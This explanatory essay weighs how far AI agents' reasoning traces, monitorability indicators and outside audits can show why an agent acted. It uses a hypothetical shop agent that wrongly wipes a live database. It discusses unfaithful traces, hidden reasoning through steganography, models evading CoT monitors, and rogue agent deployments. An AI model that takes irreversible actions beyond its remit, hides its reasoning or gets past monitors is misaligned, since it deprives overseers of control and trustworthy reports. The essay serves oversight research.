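Only its creators had used the scoresheet when they published it, and "low" and "high" are coarse grades. One of their six examples, a taxi-scheduling system, still suggests a useful change to the IEEE levels. The system combines a planner, whose explanations are reliable, with a learned component that has none, and the researchers recommend marking which answers apply to which part. An assessor could do the same for the shop's agent. If the owner asks why the deletion ran without anyone's approval, she can rely on the scaffold's code to show that none was required. If she asks why the model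 issued the command, her only evidence is the model's own explanation, which the assessment should record as unverified.

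## The case that reasoning traces are not a record of reasons

If the shop had used an older kind of program instead of a language model, its owner could have known for certain why the program issued the deletion command. Engineers have long built robots and software around explicit beliefs, goals and plans. In such a system, the reason for an action is a piece of data that selected the plan containing the action, so a logger can copy it. A language model has no such separate piece of data, and its reasoning trace is more output from the same numerical computation that produces its actions. People who stress this difference accept the IEEE levels for reporting what an agent did, but not for reporting why it did it.

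### The same deletion in two designs

In *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020) built a way to question programs of the older kind. Each plan has a trigger, a list of steps, and a condition that must follow from the program's current beliefs and goals. The program logs an event whenever it gains a belief, checks a condition, selects a plan or acts. To answer a "why" question, it works backwards through these events. For example, a robot lifted some rubble because it had selected a plan that included lifting, and it selected that plan because the plan's condition held. The user can then click on a belief in the answer, such as the robot's position, to see where the belief came from.

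Suppose the shop's software had worked like this. Its programmer would have written a plan for failing tests, which empties the database if old data is in the way and the database is a test copy. The log of the accident might contain four entries:

1. Belief added from the settings file: the database is a test copy.
2. Condition true for the plan "clear old data".
3. Plan selected: "clear old data".
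4. Action: empty the database.

The belief was false, perhaps because the code that read the settings file treated any address without the word "live" as a test copy. But the log records the actual reason the plan ran. The program can select this plan only if its beliefs meet the plan's condition, so the plan would not have run without the false belief, and the investigator knows to fix what caused it.

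The language model wrote almost the same thing in its trace, "this is the test database, safe to reset", before it issued the command. But no part of the agent had to check that sentence before the command could go through. The model generated the sentence, which became part of its input, and then generated the command in the same way. The sentence may have led the model to issue the command. But the model might have issued it anyway, because its training data contained many scripts that clear a database before a test, and it might have written the sentence because such sentences usually come before such commands.

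The older design has limits too. Koeman and colleagues' explanations end at perception, so if a camera system mistakes a shadow for rubble, the log will only show that the robot perceived rubble. When several plans fit, the program by default takes whichever comes first in the code, and the prototype couldn't explain why it had passed over the others. The evaluation was also thin, with the developers of a drone program for inspecting oil rigs looking at sample explanations and confirming that these would be useful to their users. Still, a reason in such a log did contribute to the program's choice.

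Some newer systems combine the two designs. NatBDI, described in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), keeps the structure of beliefs and plans but uses a language model to update the beliefs and choose what to pursue. Its log could show which plan the model selected, and this is roughly the record of high-level decisions that level 3 for investigators requires. Level 4 requires an account of why the model selected that plan, which the log would not show.

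Using a language model only to phrase the explanations creates a similar problem. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) presents a method that draws a robot's explanations directly from the tree of conditions and actions that controls the robot. The paper notes that explanations from a language model are not guaranteed to match the tree.

### Three requirements for an explanation

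Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out what a trace would have to do to count as a faithful explanation. They have three requirements, and a trace must meet all of them:

- **Procedural soundness:** the steps follow the right standards for the task, such as logic or the law.
- **Causal relevance:** the conclusion depends on the steps. If someone can replace a statement with its opposite and still get the same answer, the statement was irrelevant.
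- **Completeness:** the trace discloses all the relevant causes of the conclusion, though it need not match every operation inside the network.

They argue that traces often fall short on each. In one of their examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the model must have got 13 some other way. In another, researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, and the model still answers 12. Traces also leave out hints in the prompt that changed the answer, although how often varies a lot between models and tests.

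Barez and colleagues think the main cause is that a network does many things in parallel, while a text can present only one line of reasoning. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model may simultaneously recall the answer, match the problem to the eight times table and compute the division. A trace that describes long division would leave out most of this. They acknowledge that the evidence on mechanisms is still emerging and comes mainly from smaller models.

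Soundness seems the wrong test for an accident investigation, since the investigator is often looking for a bad reason. Suppose the shop's agent inferred that any database with old orders must be a test copy, and acted on that. A trace that reported this inference would give her the reason she was looking for, even though it would fail the first requirement, soundness. She needs the trace to be causally relevant and complete.

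The square-root experiment also shows only that the written step wasn't necessary, not that it did nothing. Barez and colleagues themselves describe networks with several routes to an answer, where one can take over if researchers block another. The model may therefore have been using the written step until someone deleted it.

Completeness is the most disputed requirement. Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint may make a trace incomplete without making it unfaithful.

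### How a trace can mislead

A trace may be a justification after the fact. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4" in the prompt. The model wrote a derivation that included some invented arithmetic and ended in 4. An analysis of the network's internals found that the hint had produced the answer and that the derivation had little effect on it. An agent that was going to clear the database anyway could have written "this is the test database" in much the same way.

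A trace may also help the computation without describing it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person forgets everything, reads the board again and may add one word. The person could solve hard problems this way, but the board would hold what they needed for the next ten seconds, and much of their thinking would never appear on it.

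Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones. A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 before 42 uses those numbers to calculate 42, but the list doesn't show how. The program may have multiplied the earlier numbers in pairs and added the results (1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1), or it may have used a shortcut formula, which at this point in the sequence multiplies 14 by 3. If the program had answered 43 instead, a reader couldn't locate the error from the list alone.

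In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a trace matters by restarting a model from each step 50 times and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in almost identical words, that it might have made an error, first in the problem's set-up and later in the position of point A. The first remark did not change the model's chance of reaching its original answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

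Capable language models that judged the steps from the text alone beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. With extra training, they became fairly good at finding the important steps in traces that ended in a wrong answer, but not in traces that ended in a correct one. This is mildly encouraging for investigators, who mostly deal with failures, but the traces came from small models working mainly on mathematics.

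Finally, a trace may hide some of its meaning from human readers through steganography.

None of this shows that traces always go unused. The program that writes 14 as a step toward 42, for example, uses the 14. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that people should therefore judge faithfulness task by task.

### What a level 4 log would contain

A developer could save every trace and submit the file as the log of reasons that level 4 for investigators requires. But the file would contain only claims about why the agent acted. On the sceptical view, an assessor should therefore rate the agent no higher than level 3, however detailed and readable the traces are.

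Many developers may not see the difference. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces treated the traces as a way to interpret a model. So did 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems, the field for which IEEE wrote the standard.

The developer might try to improve the log by adding a "reason" field to every tool call, so that the model states its reason as it acts. Winfield's log format for social robots has a similar optional field. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) gives some grounds for doubting this approach. In its experiment, an agent had to report on its own state within its tool calls. The researchers changed what the surrounding text suggested but kept the agent's functional state fixed. Faithful reports would have stayed the same, but these changed. The result only partly applies, because the agent was reporting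 a state rather than its reasons for an action, but it suggests that reporting at the time of the action isn't enough to make a report faithful.

The investigator also has to judge whether the particular trace from the shop is faithful, and she could not settle that from a finding that the model's traces usually are. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for individual cases. It maps how information flows through the network as the model writes, and compares this map with the written reasoning. The detector outperformed earlier methods on four sets of test cases, but it needs access to the network's internals.

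Winfield and colleagues expected level 4 to need access of this kind, so the sceptical view doesn't permanently rule out that level. The developer would have to support the logged reasons with evidence from outside the trace.

### The comparison with human witnesses

One reply is that people also explain their own reasons unreliably. Barez and colleagues cite classic experiments in which people gave plausible but wrong explanations of their choices. They also cite studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, in which the hemisphere that handles language made up reasons for actions the other had started. Courts and accident investigators take statements from people despite this unreliability. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard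 because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

The comparison holds in one important respect, because a statement can be useful evidence without being complete or certain. Whether or not the sentence "this is the test database" caused the deletion, it gives the investigator a good reason to open the settings file. The agent also wrote it before the deletion, so it resembles a pilot's remark on a cockpit voice recording more than an interview with the pilot a week later.

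But the weakness of human explanations is a reason to want better records, and engineers can build those into a machine. Aircraft carry flight data recorders even though surviving pilots can describe what happened. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh likewise defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

The comparison also fails on what makes a statement evidence. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, takes two conditions from philosophy. A statement about oneself has to refer to the speaker, and it has to depend on the state it reports. A witness who says it was raining gives evidence because the rain is one of the reasons she says so. People's statements usually meet both conditions without anyone checking. Šekrst's experiments cover only small models' statements about consciousness, so the conditions are more useful here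 than the findings.

There is some evidence that larger models lack the special knowledge of themselves that would make their accounts of themselves reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that, across nine evaluations, models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly described AI assistants in general. Such descriptions are weak evidence of what a particular model did in a particular case.

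Cross-examination may not help much either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to identify a teenager's writing and explained their mistakes after being given the answer. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, with one admitting that it had treated enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six when it judged the texts blind. A lawyer who obtained such an admission would have learned little about what went wrong.

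Peters adds in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* that people who give a reason often then try to live up to it. A loan officer who says she refuses applicants with incomes below £32,000 has some incentive to apply the same rule to the next applicant, which makes her explanation a more reliable guide to her future decisions. An agent may stay consistent with its earlier reasons while they remain in its prompt, but a new task normally starts without them.

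Researchers may eventually be able to test a model's testimony by examining the mechanisms that produced it, which no court can do with a person's. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes comparing the mechanisms that produce a model's behaviour with those that produce its report of that behaviour. If the behaviour and the report share an immediate cause, that is evidence that the report is grounded in what it describes. The experiment is only a proof of concept. Still, a developer who could show such a shared cause for the shop's agent would have a fair claim to level 4.

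## The case for accepting traces under stated conditions

Few developers could show that an agent's action and its stated reason share a cause inside the network. People who take a middle position think a developer should be able to earn level 4 with less evidence. They argue that an incomplete reasoning trace can still be evidence of an agent's reasons, provided someone has shown that traces are informative for that model and type of task. Similarly, an X-ray leaves out most of what is happening in a wrist, but doctors treat it as good evidence of a fracture because researchers have measured how often X-rays miss one.

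### Why hard tasks are different

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues give two reasons in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a trace might be informative. A model may need to write out its reasoning to do the task, or it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to. The first reason is stronger, because a model that only tends to write out its reasoning could stop if it learned that someone was reading.

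The argument that models need their traces rests on a limit of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer's layers can carry out only so many dependent steps before it has to use its trace as working memory. On a hard enough task, the trace therefore contains information that the model uses.

A person may still not understand that information, because a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't do this, since they learned language from human text. They also acknowledge that a trace might contain only the innocent-looking part of the reasoning.

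In July 2025, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues used the same distinction to explain why earlier experiments had found so many uninformative traces. Those experiments mostly used questions that the model could answer without writing anything. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Emmons and other researchers at Google DeepMind, repeats the point that the trace may be a rationalisation on an easy task but is part of the computation on a hard one.

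Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this difference inside two large open models. They stopped each model at many points in its trace and used a small trained classifier to predict its final answer from the activations, and another language model to predict it from the text. On general-knowledge questions, the classifier often predicted the answer correctly near the start of the trace, well before the other model could do so from the text. On graduate-level science questions, both predictions started near chance and improved together.

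The researchers also scored the mismatch between the two rates of improvement, with 0 meaning a match. The model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones, while GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227. The same science questions therefore showed the need for reasoning much more clearly in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS, so an assessor who calls a task hard needs to specify the model.

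METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested hard and easy reasoning differently in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems they could not solve, together with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. METR counted the trace as necessary if the model, answering without one, gave the clue's answer a probability of 1% or less.

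In 21,272 runs with clues of that difficulty, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This result is impressive, but the standard was fairly lenient. A trace would pass even if the model said it had seen the numbers in a dream, as long as it then showed the calculation. An investigator reading that trace would learn how the model got its answer but be misled about where the numbers came from.

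### When a necessary trace still leaves something out

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against relying on necessity alone in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. In one task, the model chose among ten thyroid conditions, given 22 facts about a patient. They looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace, then deleted one fact at a time and sampled many new traces to see how often the diagnosis changed.

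For one small model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses in these cases, but sex almost never appeared as a factor in the traces. The model couldn't reach the diagnosis without the written reasoning, so it can't have produced the reasoning afterwards. A further test suggested that sex had influenced the reasoning itself, not just the final step.

Bürger and colleagues conclude that a model may need a trace for the task without needing it for the particular factor an observer cares about. They expect traces to become reliable when the model has to spend many consecutive steps mainly on that factor, but they have not tested this. They used small models and harmless tasks. Still, the finding shows that an assessor has to establish more than that a task is hard.

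### The five conditions

Davies and Bearman treat necessity as the first of five conditions, each of which matters only if the earlier ones hold. For each condition, they propose an indicator that developers could report.

**The trace exists and the model depends on it.** The indicator for this condition is that qualified third parties have access to raw traces and to details of the model's architecture that they can check. If developers stopped producing traces, these third parties would notice at once. They also need the architectural details because a model could keep writing traces while doing more and more of its reasoning internally.

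Researchers have begun to quantify how much computation a model could do internally. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps, and they calculate upper limits on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a version that can be calculated before training from the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer plans to run the model. They want developers to report it alongside direct tests of traces. A low figure would support the claim that long reasoning has to appear in the trace, but it would not show that the trace represents that reasoning faithfully.

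**The trace is readable.** Developers would report the average legibility of traces for several types of task, on the scale from 0 to 4. A language model would grade the traces after being calibrated against human graders.

**The trace is faithful.** Davies and Bearman want a set of tests because each kind of unfaithfulness needs its own test. Testers would plant cues and reword traces. They would also alter or remove steps to see whether performance drops as it should. Developers would report results from before and after the later stages of training to show whether that training made the traces less faithful.

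**A monitor catches harm using the trace.** The indicator is the share of harmful behaviours that the monitoring system misses in standard scenarios. Developers would also have to disclose important differences between the system they tested and the one they run. A readable trace can still fail this condition, for example if the agent's reasoning convinces the monitor that a forbidden action is allowed.

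**The trace adds to what actions alone show.** To test this, developers would compare monitors that see only the agent's actions, only its trace, or everything. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors that saw only actions and outputs did far worse than monitors that saw the trace. If this gap closes, either traces have become less useful or monitors have become better at judging actions. The second would be good news, and developers could then reasonably spend less effort preserving traces.

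### From 21 candidates to five indicators

Davies and Bearman chose these indicators from 21 candidates, which came from research papers, developers' publications and the five conditions themselves. Davies scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on how much it would reveal about monitorability, whether a method for measuring it exists, whether an outsider could verify it, how easily a developer could collect it, and how likely developers are to agree to disclose it. A co-author of an earlier version reviewed the scores, and about ten researchers commented on the leading candidates.

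| Condition | Chosen indicator | Score out of 25 | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists and needed | Access to raw traces, plus architecture details | 22 and 17 | Share of reasoning done outside the trace (16) |
| Readable | Legibility rating | 18 | Coverage and length of traces (18) |
| Faithful | Rewording, cue and alteration tests | 20, 19 and 19 | Change in faithfulness after training (18) |
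| Monitor catches harm | Share of harmful behaviour missed | 19 | Real incidents in which an agent got past a monitor (18) |
| Adds to actions | Gain from access to the trace | 16 | Computing power per token of reasoning (16) |

They picked the best candidates within each condition and settled the two ties in favour of the more direct measure. If they had taken the five highest-scoring candidates overall, three would have been tests of faithfulness and none would have covered readability or the value that traces add. Two of the five indicators are bundles, so the five contain eight of the 21 candidates.

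Davies and Bearman warn that they defined only the scores of 1 and 5, so small differences don't mean much. A bigger problem for a transparency standard is that two of the five questions are about what developers would find easy or acceptable. How much a developer optimised its model's traces during training got full marks for informativeness but only 12 points overall, mostly because outsiders can't verify it and developers want to keep it secret. That is a sensible reason to leave it out of a voluntary disclosure, but a weaker one for leaving it out of a standard for accident investigators, who might want to know it even if the developer objects.

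### An amended level 4

The five indicators are meant for system cards, but they could also help IEEE decide what counts as a reason at level 4 for investigators. IEEE could amend that level to accept a raw reasoning trace if the developer attaches current measurements of all five properties, taken from the same model version and type of task. Otherwise the agent would stay at level 3.

Some of the measurements would need to change for accident investigations, because Davies and Bearman's last two conditions concern a monitor that catches harm while an agent is working, and investigators start work afterwards. A developer could instead stage accidents with known causes, give one group of investigators the full log and another the log without traces, and compare how often each group finds the cause.

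Emmons and his colleagues designed the legibility rating for traces that end in a correct answer, so that a model's confusion would not lower the score. Five models from 2025 averaged over 97% of the maximum on this measure. But an accident often begins with a confused model, so the developer would have to rate failed runs too.

IEEE would also need to set pass marks. Davies and Bearman deliberately leave the choice of tests to developers, partly to make the indicators harder to game, but an assessor who has to answer yes or no needs to know how much unfaithfulness is too much. Testing could also be expensive. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and cost limited them to relatively small models.

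In a January 2026 brief also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. It also asks them, other things being equal, to prefer architectures that need traces for long reasoning. No leading developer fully covers all five of Davies and Bearman's indicators.

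The Forum doesn't recommend that developers publish the traces themselves, because public readers might create pressure to tidy them up. The amended level doesn't require publication. An investigator needs the raw trace from the accident, and qualified third parties need enough traces to check the measurements.

### One log, two levels

Suppose the shop restores its database from a backup that lacks the last two days of orders. The agent then has to use bank records, courier records and emails to work out how much to refund each customer from those two days, allowing for discounts and earlier partial refunds. It also has to prepare a database for testing, which includes deciding whether to clear it first. A single log records both jobs in the same format and includes raw traces for each.

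The traces are equally readable, but the developer's other tests give very different results for the two jobs (the figures are invented):

| Test | Refunds | Clearing the database |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes its usual decision without a trace | 1 of 300 runs | 291 of 300 runs |
| Decision changes when testers alter a key step in the trace | 287 of 300 runs | 21 of 300 runs |
| Trace mentions a planted factor that changed the decision | 97 of 100 runs | 34 of 100 runs |

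The agent can't calculate the refunds without writing out its steps, and changing a step nearly always changes the refund. If a customer receives £340 too much and the trace shows that the agent overlooked an earlier partial refund, the investigator has probably found the reason. If staged accidents confirm that traces help investigators find such errors, the log qualifies for level 4 for refunds.

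In the database case, the agent almost always makes the same choice with or without a trace. When testers replace "this is the test database" with "this may be the live database", the agent usually clears the database anyway. The trace might still give the true reason on a particular day, but the investigator has no grounds for assuming that it does. The log therefore qualifies for level 3 for this job.

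The current standard cannot record this result because it gives each system only one level for investigators. The assessor would have to write 3, and the buyer would not learn that the refund traces are better evidence. IEEE could fix this fairly easily by allowing a separate level for each type of task, much as Winikoff and colleagues recommend marking which explanations apply to which part of a system.

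The agent needed little reasoning to empty the shop's database, so the amended level 4 would probably not have covered the original accident, in which the orders were lost. This problem would be harder to fix. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions take little reasoning, and that there will be more of them as people trust agents with more high-stakes work.

Even the refund traces have limits. In tests, the agent mentioned 97% of the factors that the testers thought to plant. If it also gives larger refunds to customers who write angry emails, nobody will find out until someone varies the tone of the emails. The investigator, like the doctor with the X-ray, would know the error rate but not whether the case in front of her is one of the errors.

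### When the conditions lapse

Critics object that measurements of one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed a substantial decrease in monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra. Training that penalises the content of traces can make them less revealing. However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three deliberately degraded models.

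Supporters can reply that this is why the measurements have to be current. A level 4 grade would lapse whenever the developer changed the model, and so would a level 5 grade, because the investigators' levels are cumulative. But companies often replace the model behind an agent without changing anything else. If the shop's agent switched to a new model on Monday and deleted something important on Wednesday, the investigator would have a log that looked like last week's and no current measurements for judging how far to trust it.

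## The case for grading outsiders' access instead

If the investigator could test the new model herself, she could repeat the measurements and look for causes that the developer had never thought to test. People who hold the fourth view want a transparency standard to grade how deeply an independent party can examine an agent, regardless of what its developer tells each stakeholder group. Logs, explanations and faithfulness scores would still matter, but mainly as things for an outsider to check.

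IEEE 7001 grades outsiders' access to a small extent, since its higher levels for certifiers let them repeat the developer's tests. But an examiner who only repeats those tests will mostly find the problems the tests were designed to find.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the argument that later proposals build on. At the time, outside auditors of leading models could do little more than send queries and read the outputs, which is called black-box access. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations, and lets auditors retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers records of how the developer built, tested and deployed the system. Raw reasoning traces have no separate place in this scheme, but they now belong just above black-box access because developers often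 withhold them.

Suppose an examiner is looking into the shop's lost orders. With queries alone, she can rebuild the agent's prompt and run it 200 times, changing one detail at a time. If the agent empties the database about as often with "live" in the settings file as with "test", that wording probably wasn't the cause. This is better evidence than anything the agent wrote about itself. But she can only discover the influence of details she thinks to vary, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Casper and colleagues add that she can't study a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows her test cases could also correct the outputs on those cases and leave the flaw in place.

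Raw traces would show her whether the agent ever mentioned the database's address. She could also repeat the developer's planted-cue tests and, if allowed to edit traces, the tests that alter a step. But she would still be inferring the agent's computation from the text it produced.

Activations let the shop's examiner look for information that the model never wrote down. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor worried that a model panders to its users' politics. By querying the model, the auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't pander. If a classifier can't tell from the model's internal representations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two differently. The examiner could replay the logged prompt and use a similar classifier to tell live databases from test ones. If the classifier indicated "live" when the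 model wrote "this is the test database", the model had probably encoded the warning, and clearer database names might not have helped. She still couldn't be sure that the model used the information, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

Training records and staff interviews could explain why the model behaves this way in general. The records might show that the developer rewarded the model for passing tests and never penalised it for losing data. An engineer might remember an earlier version doing the same thing in an internal trial. The examiner could not discover from the weights that the company already knew about the behaviour.

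These kinds of access can't be neatly ranked, because an examiner can have documents without the model, or the weights without any record of the training data. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A single access grade from 0 to 5 would hide such differences, so Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had and what methods they used.

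Deeper access isn't always necessary either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries are the minimum for an informative audit, because they give direct evidence of how the system behaves, work regardless of its internals and carry fewer risks. Queries might be enough for the shop's owner, who mainly wants to know whether the agent will do it again.

### The AI Assurance Levels

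*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines access, time and methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how much confidence an auditor's conclusion about a company deserves.

| Level | Time and typical access | Can detect | Can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries, raw traces and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Any intentional concealment |
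| AAL-2 | Months at least; some access to internals, samples of training logs, incident records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

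Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 with heavy investment. Their very rough cost estimates run from $300,000 for a small AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top levels. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and so have an interest in more audits, but the limits listed for each level are candid.

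Unlike an IEEE level, an AAL indicates how thoroughly an auditor examined a company, not what the auditor found. An auditor could establish at AAL-3, with great confidence, that a company's safeguards are terrible, and a buyer who saw only the "AAL-3" rating wouldn't know.

Raw traces appear at the lowest level, so an audit under this scheme starts with reading them. Most of the extra confidence at higher levels comes from other checks, such as reproducing the company's internal tests and comparing its written policies with what staff say they do.

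The scheme also covers the shop's change of model on Monday. Auditors at AAL-2 would check that the model they examined is the one in use, and a certificate would list the model version and safety settings it depends on. A material change would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate. The investigator would still lack measurements of the new model on Wednesday, but the shop's owner would have known since Monday that the old ones no longer applied.

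### What developers have shared so far

Four competing developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already given the same outsider, METR, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw traces. They did this for the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored the models. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but could not make them highly robust.

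Davies and Bearman report that two of these developers have also said what they might share in future. Google DeepMind may grant access to raw traces if this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective. Anthropic would "generally seek" to share information about a model's architecture with evaluators if it is highly relevant to a risk assessment. Both statements leave the decision with the developer.

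In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Evaluators who work inside a company on these terms are called embedded evaluators. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can require some redactions.

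A dispute about the speed of Anthropic's research shows what outsiders can learn from access. In a public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public statement couldn't have known how close the estimate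 was to 2. This case concerned a company's research, but the same problem would apply to an agent's reasons.

The public still couldn't check METR's reasoning. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a shallower review, based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but redacted nothing. This difference is roughly what one would expect, since reviewers who see more confidential information have more that they can't publish.

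### Leaks

Developers have reasons to keep this material from the public. Rivals could use raw traces to train their own models, and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer. Anthropic considers architectural details especially likely to leak by accident.

Davies and Bearman therefore want to give access only to qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and embedded evaluators. Casper and colleagues describe ways to limit what even these parties can take away. An auditor could run tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or develop them on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. For the deepest access, auditors could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person.

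Attackers target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that someone stole one of its access keys for public models in March and that attackers probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's confidentiality policy, described in the same report, lets only the researchers directly involved know about its work on an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's employees may be a bigger leak risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

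These replies are fairly convincing for an examiner who needs to read some traces and run tests on site. They are less convincing for architecture, because an examiner who has understood a valuable design will still know it after leaving the secure room.

### Goodwill

An evaluator who depends on a developer for access has a reason not to annoy it, as METR acknowledges in its report on the pilot. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

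Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. In Gyges's view, METR has too few staff, and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also considers METR insufficiently independent, since METR itself says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The comparison with bank supervisors, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei used when he committed to embedded evaluators, is strained because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

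As remedies, Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company and that their fee not depend on what they find. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse conclusion. They admit that an auditor might still go easy on a client to keep its business, and want research into ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the company.

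Davies and Bearman suggest Independent Verification Organizations as an alternative to embedded evaluators. These would be private bodies that check developers under a government licence. A licence could make them less dependent on any one developer's goodwill, particularly if the law also gave them a right to access.

Independence would not resolve a further objection. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that people can't develop safety standards from judgments they can't inspect. The same applies to judgments about an agent's reasons. Two examiners with full access to the shop's model could disagree about whether a classifier's result means the model "knew" the database was live. If both had to keep the evidence secret, nobody else could tell which of them was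 right or improve the method.

### Users and the public

Access grades don't cover what users and the public receive, so a company could pass an AAL-4 audit and still sell an agent with no manual, no "why" function and no notice to callers that they are talking to a machine. Supporters of the grades can reply that airline passengers benefit from safety inspections without reading the reports, and that the shop's programmer would have benefited in the same way if an examiner had caught the agent's tendency to clear databases before he installed it. But once the accident has happened, an examiner's access to the weights doesn't help him.

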